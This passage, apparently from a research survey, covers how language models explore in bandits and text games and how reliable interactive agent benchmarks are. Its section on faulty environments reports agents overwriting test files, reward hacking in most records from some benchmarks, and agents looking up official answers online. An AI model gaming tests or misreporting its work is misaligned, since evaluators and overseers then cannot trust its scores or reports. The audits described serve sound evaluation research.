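All four models detected most of the problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse than the simple rule, which doesn't detect problems. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did too much. In each of its runs that scored below zero, it spent more on air freight alone than the amount by which it trailed the simple rule. GPT-5.4 often did too little. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in a rate.

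Deb and Krishnan attribute the shortfall to control rather than perception. That may be too strong, because the program had the exact probability that each problem would continue, while the models had only a verbal description. A model can correctly report that the port is congested and still misjudge how long the congestion will last. The test also involves little exploration, since orders don't affect the reports and the model can pay to check only two of the six conditions.

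### Supplying the calculations

If models explore badly because the calculations are too hard, doing the calculations for them should help. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on BanditBench, a set of 16 ordinary bandit problems and two contextual ones. The ordinary problems have 5 or 20 arms, meaningless or descriptive names, and different kinds of reward. In the contextual problems, the model sees a description of a user and recommends one of 10 or 30 films.

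In one condition, Nie and colleagues listed each arm's estimated reward and UCB's exploration bonus in the prompt, so the model only had to add the two numbers and choose the arm with the highest total. In another, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of two Google models, to predict UCB's choices from past games. They scored each setup by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other setups in which it earned significantly more reward.

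| Setup | Flash, ordinary | Pro, ordinary | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summarised history | 34.8% | 60.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| UCB's calculations | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| Trained on UCB's choices | 65.6% | Not tested | 89.3% | Not tested |
| UCB itself | 90.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The calculations helped a great deal with films, where working them out from a raw history requires a statistical regression. On the ordinary problems, they helped no more than a plain summary, and both models remained far behind UCB. On the problems where each reward was 0 or 1, Flash chose the best arm in only 16.8% of 1,000 rounds even when given UCB's numbers, compared with 65.0% for UCB. Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain that failure, because the only calculation left was one addition per arm.

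Training on UCB's choices worked much better, and the trained Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gains partly carried over to harder problems. Training on easy games with five arms raised Flash's win rate on hard games with 20 arms from 34.0% to 48.4%. But the hard games were still bandit problems, and the new users in the film task's test came from the same population as the training users.

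The result also depended on how the training data presented the history. The 65.6% came from raw histories. With condensed histories, the trained model's win rate on the ordinary problems was 28.3%, lower than without training.

### Training on varied games

UCB can't provide examples for a murder mystery or a game of twenty questions, so Tajwar and colleagues used a model's own attempts instead. Their method, Paprika, covers ten groups of information-gathering games, including Wordle, Battleship, customer service and a bandit in which the player must name the best arm. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, made at least 20 varied attempts at each training task. The researchers then trained it to imitate quick successes and to prefer them to failures or slower successes.

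Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. To test whether the improvement carried over to groups the model hadn't trained on, Tajwar and colleagues trained it on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, leaving out a different group each time. Success on the bandit rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, but success on Mastermind, where the player has to find a hidden code, hardly improved.

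The same training made the model much better at gathering information but left its multiple-choice scores almost unchanged. The version trained on all ten groups scored 46.2% on MMLU-Pro, down from 46.7% before training, and 32.8% on GPQA, down from 33.5%.

Paprika still scores each game separately. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, instead gave Qwen3-4B three attempts at the same task and rewarded it for the whole series. The model got full credit for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.6 of the credit for succeeding on the second, and 0.36 for succeeding on the third.

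Suppose one player guesses on every attempt, with a 30% chance of success each time. Another spends the first attempt exploring, which always fails, and then has a 90% chance of success on each later attempt. With one attempt, the guesser's expected score is 0.30 and the explorer's is 0. With three attempts, suppose only the first success counts, and it is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. The guesser's expected score is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.48, and the explorer's is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.57.

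The trained models behaved much as this example suggests:

| Training | Minesweeper, one attempt | Minesweeper, up to three | Online shop, one attempt | Online shop, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary method | 52.0% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Rewarded over three attempts | 44.1% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

A single-attempt test would therefore have favoured the model that learned less from its failures. The new method also raised success within three attempts from 44.1% to 55.9% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the player sees the whole board, so not all of the gain comes from finding hidden information.

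Jiang and colleagues used a text world of household chores to test two kinds of chore that they had left out of training. Success rose from 58.1% to 81.0% on cooling an object and putting it away, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on putting away two objects. The rooms and commands had appeared in training.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used entirely different games for the test. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, again with three attempts per task, and tested them on mazes and Mastermind. These are the success rates on the third attempt for the 8-billion-parameter model:

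| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Same games, one attempt at a time | 45% | 21% |
| Same games, three linked attempts | 55% | 59% |

On Mastermind, ordinary training made the model slightly worse, while linked attempts more than doubled its success rate. The two methods differed less in the mazes. After a failed first attempt, the untrained model reached an average of 1.64 new states on its second attempt, compared with 4.11 with ordinary training and 4.69 with linked attempts, so most of the increase came from ordinary training.

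The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2 on the two games. This result somewhat overstates its ability, because Lin and colleagues trained it for 100 steps and reported the saved copy that did best on these same games. Each maze attempt lasted at most nine moves and each Mastermind attempt at most three guesses, so the results provide little evidence about long searches.

### More variety and better records

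Without training the model, a tester can also change which actions it considers. Making its output more random, the obvious method, changes individual words rather than whole actions, so the model may give the same command in other words or one that the game doesn't accept.

*DORA Explorer* varies whole actions instead. On each turn in a text game, the model first decides whether to explore. If so, it lists 20 possible actions, and a program removes those the model has already tried in the same situation. The program scores the rest by the probability the model assigns to their wording, then draws one at random. The model chooses a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

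Llama-3.1-8B played the five-arm bandit from the 2024 study of GPT-4, extended to 500 rounds. At the least random setting, it had a suffix failure in 90% of runs. With DORA it had none, and it chose the best arm in 70% of rounds, compared with 82% for UCB. But a high randomness setting without DORA also removed the suffix failures, and the model chose the best arm in 68% of rounds. In the bandit, the researchers also set a fixed schedule for moving from exploring to exploiting, so the model didn't have to judge when to switch.

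DORA's advantage is clearer in the text games. In TextWorld cooking games, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.4% at the least random setting, 0% at a high-randomness setting and 44.7% with DORA. Repeats of an action in the same situation fell from 612 to 185. Choosing at random from the same list of actions did worse than not using DORA, so variety alone wasn't enough.

DORA couldn't make up for other weaknesses. In the household-chores world, Llama-3.1-8B went from no successes to one in 36 runs (2.8%). The method also needs the model's word probabilities, so it doesn't work with most commercial models.

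By removing actions that the model has already tried, DORA keeps part of the record for it. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of records more directly by changing what the model carried from one attempt to the next, during both training and testing:

| What the model kept | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier attempts | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Its own written reflections | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
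| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

The full record contains everything shown to the model, yet it was the least useful of the three in two games and practically tied for last in the third. In Minesweeper, adding it to the reflections lowered success by 6 points. The model therefore had trouble using a long history, even a complete one. However, reflections also include a plan for the next attempt.

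### Which explanation fits

Lack of skill is a good explanation for failures by small models and failures on hard calculations. Qwen2.5-7B usually failed to work out UCB's choice, and the Gemini models needed help with the film task. It is a weaker explanation for the earlier failures of models that improved by training on their own attempts. Such training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, and Tajwar and colleagues point out that Paprika depends on a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to explain improvement on games left out of training.

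The largest Gemma 2 model gives the most direct evidence of an unused skill, since it calculated correctly but mostly chose wrongly. But the prompt had told it to calculate UCB, and a model can follow a formula without understanding why an untried arm is worth a round. It may have written out the calculation and then chosen an arm by habit, without using the result, in which case it lacked a skill more general than arithmetic.

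Losing track of earlier steps explains many failures in larger environments. Lists of visited squares helped in mazes, periodic summaries helped in Alchemy, and preserving its reasoning brought GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. But losing track can't be the main problem in a bandit task whose prompt already contains a complete summary. Given such a summary, Gemini 1.5 Flash still chose the best arm in only 10.7% of 1,000 rounds on problems with rewards of 0 or 1.

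The explanations can also apply to the same model at different times. For the strongest models of late 2026, the best evidence concerns record-keeping. Only ARC-AGI-3 has tested these models with and without better memory, and the training studies all used small open models or Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### A general habit or a familiar kind of test

Training can raise a model's score on a family of tests without giving it a general habit of exploring. Rewarding models only for completing tasks can even make them explore less, as happened in text worlds. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in models trained directly on bandit tasks.

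They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on games of 50 rounds and tested them on 64 games of 300. Some learned by copying UCB's written calculations and others by reinforcement learning. These are results for the larger model:

| Player | Rounds on the best arm | Suffix failures from round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB's written calculations | 81.3% | 6.2% |
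| Rewarded for matching UCB's choice | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 4.7% |

The last of the trained models had better average results than its teacher. But in six of its 64 games, it never returned to the best arm after the halfway point. UCB failed this way in three games, and the difference could be due to chance. The untrained model had no such failures, largely because its choices were scattered. In the first 50 rounds, it chose the arm with the best average less than half the time.

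The reasoning of the model rewarded for matching UCB shows how it had learned to explore less. In 98% of its explanations, it calculated an arm's exploration bonus from that arm's pulls alone, leaving out the total number of pulls. The bonus therefore doesn't grow while an arm goes unused, so an unlucky start can rule out the arm for good. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model could earn most of its training reward by choosing the arm with the highest average reward so far, since UCB usually does the same later in a game.

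Copying was also fragile when the rewards changed. A model that had learned UCB's calculations only on rewards of 0 or 1 made systematic arithmetic errors on a new bandit with negative rewards, and these errors led it to ignore its own results.

Tests on unseen games are better evidence of a general habit, but an unseen game can still resemble one used in training. Lin and colleagues had trained their model on Wordle, which, like Mastermind, requires the player to find a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The similarity can't fully explain their Mastermind result, because Paprika's training also included Wordle and barely helped with Mastermind. But in both games the player knows from the start that something is hidden and that every guess will bring a clue. A model could learn to search well under those conditions and still trust a misleading label, or fail to recheck a rule that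 has changed, because nothing in the task prompts it to check.

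## How far scores from interactive tests can be trusted

Many of the experiments described so far used between ten and a few dozen runs per condition, so chance alone can produce large differences in scores. Scores can also be misleading because of an interactive test's harness, scoring rules or simulated people.

### Noise and cost

If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of that share (roughly the size of a typical chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is 16 percentage points for a 50% success rate over 10 runs, and 0.4 points for 80% accuracy on 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

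Ten bandit games of 100 rounds take 1,000 model calls. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 percentage points would take about 15,600 games, or nearly 1.6 million calls, compared with 10,000 calls for multiple-choice questions. Distinguishing a model that succeeds in 60% of games from one that succeeds in 50% takes about 385 games per model, or 77,000 calls in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

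The formula is also unreliable in small samples. If a model succeeds in all ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are far too small with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommend alternatives such as Bayesian methods. For example, a Bayesian calculation that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand gives a 95% probability, after ten successes in ten runs, that the true rate is between 72% and almost 100%.

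Repeated runs on the same task add less information than runs on new tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool, and adjusts the standard error when questions come in related groups. By the same logic, 39 runs on three grid maps are much weaker evidence about maps in general than 39 runs on 39 maps.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. It ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination of three open models, two harnesses and two randomness settings. The highest and lowest scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at the less random setting, because small differences in how the hardware processes the calculations can change a word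 in the model's output.

A single changed word can determine whether a model passes or fails a task. In two runs of the same task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. It failed in one run after searching a single file and putting its fix in the wrong place, and succeeded in the other after searching the whole directory.

With the typical amount of noise, detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about 9 repetitions of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Few research groups can afford that many runs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Testing a model cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. They skipped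 Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

Multiple choice is still the better way to measure small differences in knowledge, and it involves much less software that could affect the result. An easy way to improve interactive tests is to give every model the same maps or the same sequence of random rewards and compare the models game by game, so that no model scores higher just because it got an easier map. Measures closer to the behaviour in question, such as suffix failures, can also reveal a problem in fewer runs than total reward can.

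### Scoring the model or the harness

Two of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested show how much a comparison can depend on the harness. These are their average scores at the developers' recommended randomness settings:

| Model | nano-agent harness | R2E-Gym harness |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent harness, which was new to both models. The two were practically level with R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. Using the same harness for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison neutral. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem on Online Mind2Web, where Claude models did better with one browsing harness and OpenAI models with another.

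Testing every model with the same minimal harness ensures that no model wins because its developer wrote better software for the test, and it lets other researchers repeat the experiment. It also leaves record-keeping to the model, which matters if the test is meant to measure how well a model can manage a search by itself.

The main argument for testing models in their providers' own harnesses is that people use models with the provider's memory features, so a test without them may put the model at a disadvantage that no customer faces. The gap in scores between the two harnesses in ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example. However, a provider's harness may include help suited to one kind of test, and outsiders can't always inspect it.

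A company building its own software around a model can learn more from the model's score with the common harness, while a company buying the finished product needs the score for that product. For research on exploration, it is best to run both tests, as ARC Prize now does.

Specialised harnesses, by contrast, can supply part of the skill being tested. In experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, a harness written for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

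In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under its reporting criteria, testers should publish the tasks and the harness, state which ability the test should measure, report statistical significance, include simple baselines, and estimate the effect of any flaws they can't fix. None of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper met all the reporting criteria. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reporting cost and reading the logs of what agents did. On Online Mind2Web, two combinations of model and harness differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

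### Luck, detours and near misses

A model with an average success rate of one third may solve the same third of the tasks every time, or it may solve each task a third of the time. DeepSWE-preview fell between these two cases. With R2E-Gym, it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

Repeating a run can expose a lucky success, but it doesn't show whether the model took a sensible route. *DetourBench* (2026) measures this by comparing the number of actions in each run with the minimum needed to solve the task. The model investigates a question by opening records, some of which reveal others. Opening a record counts as one action, as does each workflow step, such as committing to a plan. Because the environment is small and fixed, a program can prove what the minimum is by searching every possible sequence of actions.

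If a task takes at least *L* actions and the model succeeds in *C* actions, its *attainment* is *L*/*C*. A model that takes 25 actions on a task with a minimum of 20 scores 0.8. If the model fails but could still have succeeded, the program calculates *R*, the number of further actions it needed, and the model's *progress* is 1 − *R*/*L*.

In one freight-scheduling task, a pass-or-fail score would be zero for three runs that failed in different ways. The task required at least 20 actions and allowed 30. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped after 25 actions in one run, when it needed only one more. In another run, it used all 30 and was still three short. Qwen3.6-plus committed to a wrong plan in one run and couldn't undo it.

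Five models tried 25 tasks three times each:

| Model | Success rate | Average attainment in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM-5.2 succeeded least often, but when it did succeed, it took more direct routes than DeepSeek and Qwen. This was also true on the 13 tasks that all five models solved, so the difference wasn't only because GLM solved easier tasks. On one task that every model always solved, Claude used 17.0 actions on average and GLM 21.7, with a minimum of 15. Neither repeated an action, but GLM opened more records that it didn't need.

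Of the 99 failed runs, 95 ended because the model reached the action limit, which was one and a half times the minimum number of actions needed. Half of these 95 runs were within three actions of success. A slightly higher limit might therefore have changed the success rates considerably, but the study didn't test other limits.

A second experiment in *DetourBench* reveals more about exploration. It shows that one sentence in the instructions could make the tested models look far better at finding evidence than they were. In 40 problems, the model had to find the right legal provisions, and one action let it view the rules as they stood on a given date. The instructions mentioned this view in a single sentence, which was included in half of the runs. Without the sentence, the action was still available, but the share of runs in which models used it fell from 90% to 27%, averaged over four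 models, and success fell from 81% to 40%. Claude Opus 4.8 used the view in 77% of runs with the sentence and 2% without it.

The exact minimum is a harsh standard for a player who doesn't know in advance which records matter, as is the shortest route on a partly hidden grid map. An attainment of 0.85 could therefore be close to the best anyone could expect. The researchers also chose most of the main tasks partly because the models scored differently on them, so the results don't show how common such differences are in ordinary work.

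*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) also used environments in which a program can work out the best actions, but checked the model's action at every step. Qwen3 models often chose a best action at each step and still had low success rates over whole episodes, because occasional errors added up. Giving the models the next step of an optimal plan consistently helped. The value of other help, such as an exact description of the current state, depended on the environment and the model.

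### Faulty environments and shortcuts

Interactive tests have more parts that can go wrong than a list of questions does. Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found that seven had problems with the tasks and seven had scoring that didn't reliably reflect whether the model had succeeded.

Faults in interactive tests can raise or lower scores. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a test of programming, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which cut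 one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

A later audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), used an automated system to look for such weaknesses in ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and produced ten working exploits. These flaws distort scores only if agents actually use them, and the counts don't measure how often that happens.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking in 2,385 records of runs from 15 benchmarks. For each suspected shortcut, a language model judged whether the test had exposed it, whether the agent had used it and whether the agent had received credit for using it. They found exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the records from Frontier Science and 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. Where a fair comparison was possible, the shortcut had raised the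 score by 0.45 to 1.00. The two percentages are the audit's headline figures, so they may not be typical of the other 13 benchmarks.

One AutoLab task is to find an efficient way to sort numbers. The agent submitted a published solution and got full marks. This score is not evidence that the agent can search for a new solution, although using a published one would be sensible in ordinary work. Recalled knowledge creates the same problem in Minecraft.

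A tester can also audit individual passes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied four checks to results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks:

- Does the benchmark's own scoring program give the same result when run again?
- Can the answer be traced to work the agent did?
- Did the agent avoid making a seriously false claim about its result?
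- Does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs?

Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, 42.2% of 180 passes did. Some of the remaining passes may have been deserved, because a pass also fails the audit if the scoring program can't be rerun offline or if the agent succeeds in only four of five runs. Inconsistent results between runs were the main problem on Terminal-Bench. In Agents' Last Exam, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, changed band from run to run.

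Simple bandits and grid maps are less exposed to these shortcuts because the model can do little except choose an arm or a direction, but they still need basic checks. Testers can run an agent that does nothing, which should fail, and a program that knows the solution, which should pass. They should also read some logs. *DetourBench* found during construction that its scoring program had wrongly failed 38 of 61 inspected runs because it didn't recognise different ways of writing the same citation.

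### Models that recognise a test

Some agents evidently treat tasks as likely benchmark questions. Kapoor and colleagues found logs in which agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test datasets, instead of doing the task. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, the researchers identified eight cases in which agents found the official answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper.

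In these cases, recognising the test could directly raise the score. The effect on exploration is harder to measure. A model that recognises a bandit problem may apply a textbook rule that it wouldn't use when choosing between suppliers, so its score could overstate how well it explores in real work. Gemini 3 used the ARC-AGI colour code unprompted, which suggests that models can at least recognise a familiar type of puzzle.

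A tester could isolate the effect of recognising a test by presenting the same hidden problem once as an obvious puzzle and once as ordinary work. The three scenarios that Austin and colleagues used for one bandit problem come close to this. The models' results differed between scenarios, but their general knowledge about clothes can explain that even if they didn't recognise a test. Private and newly generated tasks don't solve the problem, because a model may still recognise that it is in a test.

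### Simulated users and real people

Customer-service tests usually have a language model play the customer, because having people repeat every conversation is slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, completing up to 77.8%.

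The simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they were more cooperative than people, gave more details at once and complained less. About 29% of the messages from people were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. If a customer gives the order number and every requirement in the first message, the agent doesn't have to work out what to ask, and an interactive test should measure that skill.

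Participants' judgments also differed from τ-bench's scores. They judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Neither standard is perfect. For example, a customer may not notice that the agent has broken a company rule.

Making simulated users more realistic is difficult. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which researchers trained a user simulator on real users' messages and found that assistants did considerably worse with it. But a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested an agent with four such specialised models, and it did worse with all of them than with people, which they attribute to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions.

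In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) had a language model check each of the simulated user's messages and rewrite it if necessary. The rewritten messages had 41.2% fewer detectable defects than the originals, and people preferred them in 63.3% of 120 comparisons. These improvements to individual messages are modest, and they don't show that the agent's score moved closer to what it would be with real users.

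The methods for checking simulated users have weaknesses too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. Four earlier sets of checks detected six, five, six and none of them. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. A new set of checks detected all ten, but the researchers designed both the checks and the faults, so it may do less well on faults nobody has thought of.

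### How well simulation predicts real use

A score from simulated users can be too high or too low. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, chosen so that its success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Its simulated average was therefore 50%, close to its average of 45.2% with people in the United States. But on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

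Part of this pattern is probably chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. Such a task would look easier in any second test, whether its users were real or simulated. But chance in the sorting can't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the agent's score on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

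In both studies, people worked with only one agent. The results therefore show how far a score can shift between simulation and real conversation, but not what a buyer most needs to know, which is whether the agent that does best in simulation also does best with people. The most realistic simulator may not be the best one for predicting this. Of the six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared, the one that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like real users.

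The participants in these studies were also playing a role, so even their results may differ from those of customers spending their own money. Simulated businesses raise the same problem on a larger scale. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. To learn whether its profits there predict profits in a real shop, a tester would need several models to run both, with comparable stock, customers and human help. Even then, if three models each ran one real shop, their ranking would match the simulated one by chance one time in six.

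For customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing all the agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Scores from the smaller set are noisier. With 100 human conversations per agent, a difference of 10 percentage points between two agents near 50% is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the human check could confirm a large lead but would often miss a small one.
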